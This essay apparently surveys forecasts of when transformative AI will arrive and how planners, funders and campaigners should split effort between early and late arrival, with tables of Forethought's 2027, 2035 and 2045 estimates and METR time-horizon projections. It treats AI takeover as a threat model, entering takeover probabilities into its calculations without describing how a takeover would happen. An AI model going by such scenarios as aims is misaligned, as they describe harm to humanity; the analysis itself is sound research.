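The date affects whom to lobby, because governments change. Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's forecast gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance during the next. A campaigner who expects it before January 2029 should put more effort into Republicans, while one who expects it later has about as much reason to court Democrats as Republicans. The policies may depend less on the date. One participant in a debate about timelines said that a country facing 90% unemployment would need the same measures whether it had five years or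 seven.

In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore (2025) argues that a pause makes sense whether AI develops quickly or slowly. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, and thinks a plan that changes with every forecast is probably fragile. Some people had dropped projects that might not reach their peak until 2029 and spent months looking for something faster, as if work before the peak had no value.

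Whether the campaign for a pause is also independent of the date depends on how politics works. Shulman has argued that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest. A campaigner who accepts this needs to know roughly when that will be. Elmore thinks trying to time the campaign is too clever, and wants people to be familiar with the idea of a pause before a frightening incident makes them look for ideas. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2022 that presidents gain influence by getting laws through Congress, which suggests that campaigners shouldn't save up their influence.

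If Elmore and Hubinger are right, starting early has little downside and nobody needs to delay because of the forecast. The forecast still affects the choice of tactics. Some people within PauseAI think protests and local organising take too long and would prefer to concentrate on social media. Their preference makes sense if a pause has to begin within 6 to 12 months, as Jurkovic believes, but with ten years available they would be giving up the chance to build a movement in exchange for some publicity.

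One of Elmore's readers suggested distinguishing only between arrival in about 2 years, 5 years, 20 years and much longer, because the evidence is too weak for finer distinctions. That seems about right, and it would let planners ignore most of the monthly revisions. They would still have to respond to Jurkovic's last one, which moved AGI from nearly four years away to about one.

### Disruption that comes in stages

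People who doubt that AGI is close can still expect AI to cause major disruption before it arrives, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale allows for this. Someone who runs automation projects at an engineering consultancy estimated that existing models could take over 50–60% of the firm's tasks and services, given a year or two to integrate them. This is one manager's guess, and it doesn't translate directly into job losses, because a firm that automates half its tasks may take on more work.

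Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) takes the idea of stages further, arguing that by the time the most dangerous systems appear, the world may have changed so much that plans designed for today are nearly worthless. AI might first bring much faster economic growth, for example, or robots that reshape manufacturing. Planners might then wish they had prepared to use enormous political will, to cope with inadequate governments, or to run large automated research projects. According to *The first type of transformative AI*, the post that announced the article, working out which changes will come first is at least as important as improving timeline forecasts.

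This is a good reason not to plan around a single date, but timing still matters, because preparing for a sequence of changes makes sense only if there is enough time between them. In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Karnofsky suspects that there may not be. He thinks people may exaggerate the gap when they treat mass unemployment as a near-term problem and world-transforming AI as a long-term one. An AI that could do enough jobs to keep unemployment high might also be able to do much of the work of scientists and engineers. A retraining scheme would have time to work if the two stages were ten years apart, but if they were one year apart, the jobs it trains people for would disappear before many had enrolled.

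Early disruption could also make later disruption better or worse. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list challenges that an explosive acceleration in AI would bring, including new weapons, concentration of power and reckless competition between states. Weaker AI already brings milder versions of these, and a society that handles them badly may be too unstable to deal with the severe ones. But a bad early shock might frighten a government into acting while it still can. The formula can account for this if each harm has its own arrival date and the later stakes depend on how the earlier stages went, which requires several forecasts instead of one.

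### When "long" timelines became short

Sceptics about advanced AI used to justify not preparing by saying there was plenty of time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that this reason has largely gone. Before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant about 10 or 20 years, and people with "long" ones saw no sign that AI would become very advanced within 30. To show how bold the short timelines seemed, Toner cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

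By April 2025, the forecasts of company leaders and well-known sceptics ranged from about 3 to 20 years. Toner wants governments and researchers to use that time to develop independent checks on companies, technical expertise in government, an international consensus on safety, and better ways to measure and understand AI. Any of these could take many years.

Some long timelines have since shortened. Ord's example of someone with long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

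When someone shared the opening of Toner's essay on a forum, a commenter objected that long timelines had become short only in tech circles. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI could soon do their jobs, and answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought people in tech might equally underestimate physics. AI has improved a lot since, so the physicists' reaction is weaker evidence now than it was then. It does show that an argument that depends on a forecast won't persuade people who reject the forecast.

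Toner's argument would also fail if forecasts went back to 50 years. With current forecasts ranging from 3 to 20 years, it gives good grounds for starting to prepare but few for choosing between preparations, since a ten-year programme may or may not finish in time.

Even with equally high stakes, the date affects how urgent the work is. Suppose a funder is certain that superintelligence will arrive in 40 years and wants to finish a ten-year project before then. Money that grows by 5% a year after inflation doubles in about 14 years, so the funder could wait that long, run a project twice the size and still finish 16 years early. If an equally dangerous superintelligence were 20 years away, the same wait would leave only six years for the project.

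Some kinds of preparation are harder to do later because they depend on ideas that people have only after thinking about a problem for a long time. Ord gives an example in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear-capable bombers, each had to convince the other that it really had destroyed its planes. Eventually somebody thought of sawing them in half with a circular saw, in view of the other side's spy planes. A funder who expected superintelligence in 40 years would therefore have good reason to pay a few people to start thinking now, even if the large grants could wait.

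## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

No funder knows whether superintelligence is two years away or 40. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people should stop trying to settle whether the date is early or late, and plan for not knowing. In an essay for Forethought, he recommends "broad timelines", meaning a forecast that spreads its probability over decades and a collection of projects that together would help across most of that range.

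### Why Ord's forecast is so wide

Ord's first argument is based on disagreement among experts. When two equally good forecasters disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. Someone who is sure that AI will transform the world within five years instead has to believe that equally well-informed people who expect 2040 are almost certainly wrong. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence.

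Ord also points out that experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions had the same shape and overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks a planner could reasonably average the three.

Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Ord is happy to summarise this as "we don't know", but the forecast puts far more probability per year before the median than after it. Ord gives the first five years about a 20% chance, which leaves 30% for the period from about 2031 to 2038, or roughly four percentage points a year. After the median, the forecast averages less than half a point a year for the rest of the interval.

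Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top human experts into US presidential terms, to show what a single date leaves out. The forecast puts 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later years. A campaign group that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. It would ignore the present administration and have nothing ready if AI this capable took until 2040.

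These percentages are already out of date. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier again. In late November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert at more than 50%. This milestone is slightly different, but the probability Kokotajlo assigns to arrival during the current term has probably almost doubled in less than a year.

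Erdil gave the same event about 20%. According to Patel, the two agreed that the difference was not huge, because civilisation needs a plan on either figure. The difference matters little for deciding whether to prepare at all, but a project that helps only if AI arrives before 2029 is worth at least two and a half times as much on Kokotajlo's figure as on Erdil's.

The argument from disagreement also depends on the experts forecasting about equally well, and lately they haven't. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. These results are a reason to move some probability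 towards early dates, but not to narrow the forecast, because someone who correctly predicted 18 months of progress might still be badly wrong about how much more AI needs before it transforms the world.

### Hedging is different from betting

A minister who hears that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive should plan for both early and late arrival rather than pick the most convenient date. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compares the situation to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which wouldn't be ready in a year but might save the town in ten. The town shouldn't wait for the experts to agree, because they may not do so until the eruption has begun.

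Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against early arrival. By this he means giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI arrives early. Betting on early arrival, by contrast, means neglecting the other dates.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. A community of 100 researchers thinks early and late arrival are equally likely. The good done is the square root of the number of people working, so four times as many people do only twice as much good. Work aimed at one arrival date is useless if AI arrives at the other.

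| Preparing for early arrival | Preparing for late arrival | Expected good if both kinds of work are equally valuable | Expected good if early work is three times as valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.3 | 15.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

If preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival are equally valuable, a community of 100 researchers should split evenly. If early work is three times as valuable, 90 should do it, and the other ten do more good preparing for late arrival. These splits assume diminishing returns within each kind of work. If the hundredth researcher added as much as the first, a threefold advantage would justify having everyone prepare for early arrival.

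Ten of the 100 people can spend their whole careers on late arrival while the other 90 ignore it, so no one has to hedge personally. Ord wants people who can achieve something now to keep doing so. He also thinks people with a rare chance to build an institution or rise in government shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, similarly suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very early arrival, and high-school students on later arrival, even if they all share one forecast.

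Slow projects can also be worth doing even after a large discount for early arrival. Ord's five-year book project loses only about a fifth of its expected value, though he allows that others might lose as much as half. To match a quick alternative, a slow project with a loss in that range has to do 1.25 to 2 times as much good before the discount. If the quick project is also three times as valuable because it prepares for early arrival, the slow one has to do 3.75 to 6 times as much.

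Some projects would clear even that. In 2009 Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks this has done thousands of times as much good as donating alone would have. But few organisations grow like that, and their founders can't know in advance which will. Although Ord defends slow projects, he guesses in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong* that about half of the people whose best plan would otherwise pay off in the 2030s should switch to something quicker.

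Ord suspects that people often reject slow projects because they fear regret. An author whose manuscript was with the typesetter when transformative AI arrived would feel like a fool for having spent years on it. But writing the book might still have been the best choice given what the author knew at the start. Ord had similar doubts about writing *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, because AGI might have come too soon. People working on those threats now tell him they do so because they read the book.

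### Which arrival dates deserve extra weight

The threefold advantage in the table was an assumption. Delaney's summary of the arguments gives several reasons why early work might be more valuable. Fewer people will have had time to get involved, so each person makes more difference. It is also easier to prepare for a world in which today's companies, techniques and politicians still matter. And, as with work on a pause, people who prepare for early arrival can switch to later scenarios if AI doesn't come early.

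Arithmetic supports the last of these reasons. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 10, a team that wants to put equal work into both cases should spend all of the first five years on the earlier one. If AI hasn't arrived by then, the team has another five years for the later one. This plan is harder to apply to work that has to happen in sequence. A treaty might need years of diplomacy before anyone drafts a text, and a movement that needs ten years to grow can't do it in five.

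That difficulty is one of Delaney's reasons to favour later dates. Another is that many people in AI safety are at the start of their careers and will have more influence in ten years. Campaigners who find the current US administration unreceptive to AI regulation may also do better under a later administration.

Two more of Delaney's considerations conflict, and which one applies depends on how likely catastrophe is. If it is unlikely, most of the danger probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, so people who want to prevent catastrophe should focus on that case. But if catastrophe is very likely, humanity probably survives only if AI arrives later, and effort spent preparing for early arrival may be wasted.

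One way to model this is to assume that effort changes a risk most when the odds are close to even, and hardly at all when the outcome is nearly certain. On a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the effect of a little extra effort is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the risk. If the risk is 30% when AI arrives early and 5% when it arrives late, the same effort reduces the early risk about four times as much (0.21 against 0.0475). If the risks are 99% and 80%, it reduces the late risk about sixteen times as much (0.16 against 0.0099). Optimists and pessimists about the risk could therefore agree on when AI will arrive and still have opposite priorities.

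Late arrival also leaves more time to gather people and money. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on AI risk, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be between 2 and 6 times as large after eight years, and between 6 and 56 times as large after 18. The upper figure is implausible, since movements can lose momentum or abandon their original aims. Governments and other funders would also get involved during those years, and might solve much of the problem without the community's help.

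Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*, the post that discussed the master's degree, tries to quantify these advantages by multiplying each period's decision importance by the leverage of working on it.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
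| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The leverage column alone moves the period before 2029 from the smallest share to the largest. Nobody has good grounds for preferring factors of 3 and 1/3 to factors of 2 and 1/2, which would make the shares 32%, 26%, 21% and 21%, close to an even split.

Delaney thinks the arguments for early arrival are a bit stronger and suggests focusing on the date by which a forecast gives AI a 30% chance of arriving. For the imaginary forecaster whose median was 2036, that would be about the end of 2032. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says planners should in theory weigh every date by its probability. The rule still leans towards early arrival without treating the earliest plausible year as a deadline.

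### Forethought's estimate for 2027, 2035 and 2045

The best-known detailed comparison of early and late arrival is a January 2026 note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor for Forethought. They imagine that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very probably do this first, with no binding international agreement on transformative AI in place. By 2035, AI at today's level or better would have had a decade to spread through the economy, and China would have a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead.

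MacAskill and Taylor treat preventing an AI takeover separately from improving a future without one. They estimate how good the future would be if no takeover happened, because people who argue for concentrating on early arrival usually consider only how much they can reduce the risk of takeover.

They assume that nearly all the value lies in a "near-best" future, one about as good as any that humanity could achieve. Getting there requires avoiding a takeover, and then four more things have to go right:

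- No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, wipes out humanity or does lasting damage to civilisation.
- Enough of the people with power have values that would lead somewhere good if they thought carefully.
- They do think carefully, and they manage to strike bargains with people who want something different.

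Each probability assumes that everything before it has gone right, so multiplying the four gives the chance of a near-best future without a takeover.

| What has to go right | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
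| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Published total** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Taylor's total is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21 for 2027 and 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27 for 2035. MacAskill's total is 0.801 × 0.985 × 0.160 × 0.345 = 0.044 for 2027 and 0.865 × 0.97 × 0.195 × 0.416 = 0.068 for 2035.

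Taylor's published total of 0.14 for 2045 doesn't match the probabilities above it, which multiply to 0.157. MacAskill's multiply to 0.042, a trivial difference from the published 0.043. Using 0.157 leaves Taylor's order of the three dates unchanged but reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from a factor of 1.93 to about 1.75.

For people choosing what to do now, the most important comparison is between 2027 and 2035. On Taylor's figures, a future without a takeover is worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027 (0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29). On MacAskill's, it is worth 54% more. A researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore plan for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk in that case by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill).

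These thresholds apply if the two dates are equally likely. For someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the thresholds double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

MacAskill and Taylor think that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately may well clear the threshold, and should focus on the earlier date. If automation comes in 2027, there will probably be a shortage of skilled people rather than money.

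They favour dates closer to 2035 for funders, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in two years. With more time, new organisations could grow and train staff. Takeoff may also be slower, which might give funders a long period to pay for AI systems to do research. Hiring another thousand AI workers would be much easier than finding another thousand people.

MacAskill and Taylor tentatively suggest that people trying to improve the long-run future, for example by making AI-assisted coups harder, plan instead for dates like 2045. Such work helps only if there is no takeover, and they think a takeover is less likely if there is more time to prepare.

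This last piece of advice has the weakest support. If the chance of avoiding takeover rose from, say, 80% in 2027 to 95% in 2045, the same improvement to the future would be worth only 19% more. That gain could easily disappear if people in AI safety lost influence in the meantime. Many of them now work at or with the leading companies, and they would find it harder to reach the people running a government or Chinese project. MacAskill and Taylor also acknowledge that today's models may be unusually safe because they learn so much about human values from human writing, an advantage that a later design might lack.

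### How much the estimate can support

How the dates rank depends mainly on the least certain numbers. Taylor calls the figures in the last three rows "illegible guesses". The first two rows alone would put 2035 ahead of 2027 by only 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. Almost all of the difference comes from the rows on values and reflection, which are the hardest to check. Adding eight points to each of those two guesses in Taylor's 2027 column raises its total to 0.28, slightly above the total for 2035.

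MacAskill and Taylor say that they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made their estimates on a different day. They first thought that later dates would probably lead to better futures, because early ones seemed so chaotic, but they ended up unsure. They think the main lesson is that planners should consider the value of avoiding a takeover as well as the chance of doing so.

The assumption about near-best futures also matters. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous but imperfect world would be nearly as good as the best one might care mainly about avoiding dictatorship and catastrophe. For that person, Taylor's first two rows give 0.74, 0.77 and 0.71 for the three dates, which are too close to justify favouring any of them.

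Many of the numbers depend on assumptions about China. Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead in the 2027, 2035 and 2045 cases. Taylor puts the chance that a Chinese lead would end in extreme concentration of power at about 50%, compared with 22%, 10% and 7% for an American lead. In the 2045 case, China therefore accounts for 25 percentage points of the risk and the United States for about 2.5. MacAskill also uses 50% for China, and neither gives much argument for it.

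If a Chinese lead were only as dangerous as an American one in the same year, Taylor's totals would be about 0.22, 0.31 and 0.20. The 2045 case would still come last, partly because Taylor worries that AI will have distorted more people's values by then. MacAskill's later rows also depend on China, but the effect isn't always in the same direction. He thinks good values are much less likely to prevail if China leads, but also considers that state control of information might protect people from harmful ideas spread by AI.

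Taylor's and MacAskill's totals differ more from each other than either author's totals differ between dates. Taylor's are about four times as high, mostly because MacAskill thinks that few people have good enough values. This doesn't change which date each of them prefers, but it does change which work looks best. In the 2035 case, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.0027 on Taylor's figures and 0.0007 on MacAskill's. If takeover is unlikely, raising the chance of a near-best future by one percentage point is worth nearly 0.01 on both sets of figures, though it may also be much harder.

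The advice to researchers has also aged. When MacAskill and Taylor published the note, the end of 2027 was almost two years away, and now it is about one. In January, someone who needed six months to learn the field could have counted as able to start soon, but the same person starting now would miss half of the remaining time.

### Does the field already bet too heavily on early arrival?

Ord complains that governments neglect early arrival, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk give it too much weight. In the essay for Forethought, he says they hedge strongly against early arrival and may have started to bet on it, though he isn't sure because nobody knows everything they are working on.

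People who bet on transformative AI arriving in 2027 could be badly prepared if it arrives in 2035. Different companies might be leading by then, or governments might have taken over. Export restrictions might have backfired by encouraging China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Unemployment above 10% might have made slowing AI a popular cause, making policies that now seem impossible easy to pass. People who had compromised their principles to please today's leading company or the current president might have gained nothing lasting, and they might have lost credibility if the public remembered them for predicting 2027.

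Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates appear in the table above, replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years. Greenblatt thinks work aimed at early arrival has more leverage and is usually also useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early.

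When Rob Wiblin read this reply aloud in the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord agreed with most of it. He said he had perhaps focused too much on the chance that slow projects finish too late, and not enough on the other advantages of early work. But he denied that these advantages apply to everyone. An official with an even chance of reaching a senior post by 2035 should probably carry on, and so should the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose team is looking for an approach to AI that would give much greater assurance of safety. Governments that eventually consider delaying superintelligence may be more willing to do it if Bengio's team can offer them a credible alternative.

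Greenblatt's "most people" and Ord's "not everyone" are compatible, as the example with 90 researchers and ten shows. They would still need to settle whether the real split is closer to 90 and ten or to 99 and one. Delaney would like someone to find out how much effort goes to each range of dates. The Coefficient Giving post suggests that the field's split may be close to the post's own leverage-weighted shares, which put 44% on the period before 2029, but this is an impression, as is Ord's worry.

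The answer also depends on whose effort one counts. If governments neglect early arrival, a small field that concentrates on it could make the world's overall effort more balanced. That works only if somebody else is preparing for later dates, and on some questions perhaps nobody is. Wiblin knows of no organisation dedicated to working out what governments should do once there is no work left for people. He thinks it would take years to build a credible one, and that it would be sad if nobody tried because three years seemed too long.

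## How arrival dates are forecast, and how far to trust them

Anyone who decides that three years is too long to spend building an organisation is relying on a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Most of these forecasts use one of five methods: surveying researchers, pooling predictions from a crowd or a standing panel, estimating how much computing power AGI would need, extending the trend in the length of task AI can complete, or modelling how much AI speeds up its own development. At the end of 2026, the central dates range from 2027 to 2050, partly because the forecasts don't all predict the same event.

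### Asking AI researchers

Survey organisers describe a level of AI, ask researchers how likely it is to arrive by various years, and combine the answers into a median. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers this way in 2023, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The 2023 survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

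Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap needs explaining. Many researchers probably had no settled view, and gave a later date when the wording made them picture whole occupations disappearing. Even rephrasing a question with the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND report reviews all the main methods, point out that full automation also requires economic deployment. That would explain the whole gap only if employers took nearly seventy years to adopt machines already better than their staff, and American factories took only two to four decades to benefit from electricity.

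The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem with wording remains. Some analysts also suspect, based on a small set of old predictions, that experts place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The 2023 median of 24 years fits that pattern, but the 2022 median of 38 years doesn't.

### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same people, including AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. This makes it easier to tell a change of mind from a change of respondents. In the April–May 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

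The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't come this century. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% to include that possibility gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s.

The panelists are also predicting what other panelists will say, and a sceptical panel might take years to agree that AGI had arrived. Such questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after an error involving one, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

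A median also doesn't show how unsure the experts are. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. The forecast would therefore still be wide even if the experts agreed.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone predict, and reward accuracy with points or money. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 2070, and by early 2026 it was about 2033. Metaculus forecasts differ from LEAP's partly because a platform needs a test that somebody can check, so it has to replace "AGI" with a narrower and usually easier target. Platforms have a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but that doesn't show that they can forecast something unprecedented a decade ahead.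 In real-money markets, few people want to lock up money until the 2030s, and when few people trade, a rich participant with shares in AI companies could move the price.

### Estimating the computing power AGI would need

Some forecasters try to avoid opinion by starting from hardware. The most influential attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020). Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs, and from that how much an AI of similar ability would need. Cotra then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would put that amount within a developer's reach. The median estimate was about 2050. Progress has since been faster than Cotra assumed, and Sarma and colleagues report that updating the same kind of model with newer trends gives central estimates around 2030.

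The forecast depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power, which varies by orders of magnitude. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the forecaster thought, and the computing power used to train leading models keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, as it has since 2010, the forecast date will be only four or five years too early. But if budgets hit a limit and growth slows to a doubling every two years, the date will be twenty years too early. Nobody has shown that a machine with as much computing power as a brain would be as intelligent as one, either.

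Recent data from OpenAI suggest that forecasters may be wrong to assume a steady trend. The company published how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The measure is log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A forecast fitted to the earlier years would have missed this acceleration. The implications for AGI are much less clear, because no one can reliably infer from better code prediction whether a model could, say, run a laboratory.

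### Extending the trend in task length

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, and many of the shortest timelines rely on it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how it is calculated. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete various tasks, then estimate how an AI model's chance of success changes with task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. At that level, a one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the model itself takes.

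On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

A working year of 2,000 hours averages about 167 hours a month. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months at 3.6 months per doubling. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, based on 2019 to 2025, it would take about 18 months.

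| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | About June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | About October 2028 | July 2030 |

The two columns differ by only two months for a week-long task but by nearly two years for a year-long one. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires year-long tasks therefore needs a good estimate of the doubling time, and that depends on which years are measured. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put it at 196 days over 2019–2025, 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days.

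*METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after the January update, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had recently put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of their spending, the amount spent on it could no longer grow faster than the total. The slowdown hasn't shown up yet. Doubling every 3.6 months is still about a tenfold increase a year, the rate in the post's title, though METR's tasks have changed since then.

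Errors in the horizon itself matter less than errors in the doubling time. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a large systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the horizons were 2.3 times too long, the working month would arrive a little over four months later at the fast rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the trend itself could be wrong.

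### Why a month-long task is not a date for AGI

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon wouldn't be enough to predict when AGI will arrive. The usual horizon is the length of task that a model fails half the time. That failure rate is acceptable when failures are obvious and do little harm, but not when the task is running a power station. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

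The tasks are also unusually easy to score. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that show faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can use reinforcement learning most easily. METR's November update included some work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article from MIT Technology Review, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but forecasting a date for AGI requires knowing when they will be good enough, and the main trend line doesn't show that.

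Data from inside AI companies suggest that models handle much shorter tasks in ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, ordinary work would reach any given task length about five doublings after the benchmarks, a delay of about 18 months at the fast rate or three years at the slow one. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

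This is probably the best reason to distrust the table's dates as forecasts of useful work, but it has weaknesses. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be well ahead. Employees may also ask an AI to do things that nobody could do, which would count as failures. The calculation converts scores on one index into task lengths on another, so some of the factor of 33 may come from the conversion.

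Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes social media posts that treat the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A working month of well-specified programming differs from a month in a job, which may consist mostly of finding out what needs doing and persuading colleagues to agree.

### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts that predict the earliest arrival dates usually depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. Forecasters have to estimate how much AI speeds up research now, how quickly that speedup will grow, and how much progress a given amount of extra research will produce.

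Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's AI Futures Model first estimates when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally estimated the computing power and algorithmic progress this would take from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take humans. Lifland and colleagues call the weaknesses of that method "huge". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that Kokotajlo cut the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one between January and April because a new AI model had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates, that judgement alone brings the arrival date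 forward by about six months.

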